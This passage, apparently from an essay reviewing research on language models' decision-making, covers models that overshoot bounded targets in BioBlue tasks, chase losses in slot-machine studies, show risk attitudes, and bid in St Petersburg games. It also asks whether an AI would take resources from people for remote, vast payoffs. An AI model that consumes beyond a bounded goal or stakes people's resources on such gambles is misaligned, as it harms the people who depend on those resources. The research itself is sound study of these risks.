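Some of the tasks involved homeostasis, which means keeping a quantity near a target, as the body does with its temperature. Random changes kept pushing the quantity away from the target, and the reward fell if it went too far in either direction. Both models mostly succeeded with one quantity. With two, they often did well at first but then began to push one quantity far past its target. One model consumed more at each step than at the step before. Sometimes a model neglected one of the quantities, even though managing it wouldn't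 have affected the other.

Another task had two goods with diminishing returns and a limit on how much a model could consume per step. To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose the reward from each good is the square root of the amount, and the limit is ten units. Five units of each earn 2 × √5 ≈ 4.5, while ten units of one earn only √10 ≈ 3.2. In the experiment, both models often put everything into one good anyway. They did much better when the instructions included a hint about balancing the two, but still failed occasionally.

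In a task about using a renewable resource, two models erred in opposite directions. One consumed so much that it slowed the resource's regrowth, though it never used the resource up. The other let the resource build up to its maximum and then used too little of it.

Pihlakas and colleagues argue that the models weren't just confused, because they failed consistently and usually long before the context window was full. They suggest that a model might copy the pattern of its own recent actions instead of following its instructions, or fall back on a habit of maximising that it picked up in training. Another possible explanation is that training added up different goals linearly, which often makes it best to concentrate on one. They leave open whether the cause is a lack of ability or something closer to a tendency.

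Copying seems enough to explain many of the results. A model that has raised its consumption for five steps in a row may well continue the sequence without having any goal. One of the researchers suspects that a similar tendency explains the results of *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, a study in which models playing slot machines chased their losses and went bankrupt more often when they could choose their own targets and bets.

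Whatever the cause, the BioBlue models were not maximising their reward. Going past the target lowered it, so an expected-utility maximiser with that reward as its utility would have stopped. Bostrom's agent is different, because it keeps recounting its 32 paperclips to gain a little more expected utility. Giving an AI a bounded goal may therefore not be enough to limit what it takes, since the AI may not act on the goal as written. The overshooting is also evidence against modelling such systems as ideal maximisers. But we can't infer from two small models from 2025 how often a more capable one would make the same mistake.

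### Attitudes to ordinary gambles

A model that bets on remote chances would have to be willing to gamble. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) records how often models chose a gamble over a sure option, depending on which was worth more on average. The table gives results for seven models under the same condition.

| Model | Gamble worth more | Gamble worth less | Equal value |
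|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.5% | 10.8% | 31.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.9% | 5.6% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.9% | 53.6% | 56.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 99.9% | 0.2% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 2.6% | 27.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 97.2% | 8.6% | 38.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.3% | 10.0% | 38.1% |

Apart from GPT-4o mini, the models nearly always chose the option with the higher average payoff, and usually declined the gamble when the averages were equal. This may reflect a preference for safety. It may also reflect loss aversion, a stronger reaction to losses than to gains of the same size, because some of the equal gambles offered a gain and a loss of the same amount. The choices also depended on how the researchers ran the test. In a different condition, Kimi K2.5 took 26.1 per cent of the gambles worth less than the sure option.

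*An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) reports a similar preference in OpenAI models. Given three options with the same expected value, a model correctly worked out that a risk-neutral decision maker would be indifferent. When the models had to pick one, they chose the option without risk, although nobody had told them that safety was desirable.

This should not be very reassuring. An agent that chooses the option with the better average outcome whenever the averages clearly differ, and the safer option only to break ties, is almost risk-neutral. If it behaved the same way at every scale, it would give up ten billion lives for a 10^−20 chance of 10^40 lives.

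### Staking resources on remote, vast payoffs

A St Petersburg game offers payoffs large enough to test this. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) treats such games as a possible weapon against an agent with linear utility. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 language models how much they would pay at most to play a version with dollar prizes starting at $2. The models had to answer with a single number.

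Nearly all the models made modest bids. At the setting that makes a model's answers least random, 25 of the 28 bid a finite amount, with a median of $20. At a more random setting, 26 did, with a median of $10. The rest made infinite bids, which is what the expected value implies.

Huang and colleagues then limited the game to 20 tosses to test whether the models' caution had a consistent basis. This reduced the game's expected value from infinity to $21, and 25 or 26 of the models, depending on the setting, bid in line with that value. Many models must therefore have offered more for the limited game than for the unlimited one, even though the unlimited game never pays less and sometimes pays more. No utility function that rises with money could produce both bids. The models seem to have imitated a cautious human when the expected value was infinite, and bid according to the expected value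 when it was finite.

Changing the player's wealth from $100 to $10,000 often made little difference to the bids. Asking models to answer like a human often lowered their bids, but mostly didn't change how they responded to changes in the game.

A bid of $10 is also consistent with very different attitudes to vast payoffs. An agent with linear utility would bid $10 if it thought that whoever ran the game could pay at most $512. (The first nine possible prizes each add $1 to the expected value, and all longer games together add another $1.) An agent with bounded utility might make the same bid, and so might a model that had read that people usually offer about $10. The dollars were hypothetical, so the models gave up nothing by bidding any of these amounts.

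Other evidence points the opposite way. The small model Qwen3-8B almost never chose the safe option in gambles with astronomically large stakes before Zhang and colleagues trained it to be risk-averse. Those choices were also hypothetical, and they are clearer evidence that the model was willing to chase enormous prizes than that it would do so at odds like 10^−20.

Researchers could learn more by giving a model control of resources that simulated people depend on, then offering it a series of gambles in which the chance of success shrinks while the payoff grows. An agent with u = w would require ten times the payoff each time the chance fell to a tenth. An agent with bounded utility would eventually refuse every offer, and an agent that ignores very small probabilities would abruptly stop accepting offers once the chance fell below some threshold. Nobody appears to have published such a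 test, so there is no direct evidence on whether any AI system would take resources from people for the kind of project Kruel described.
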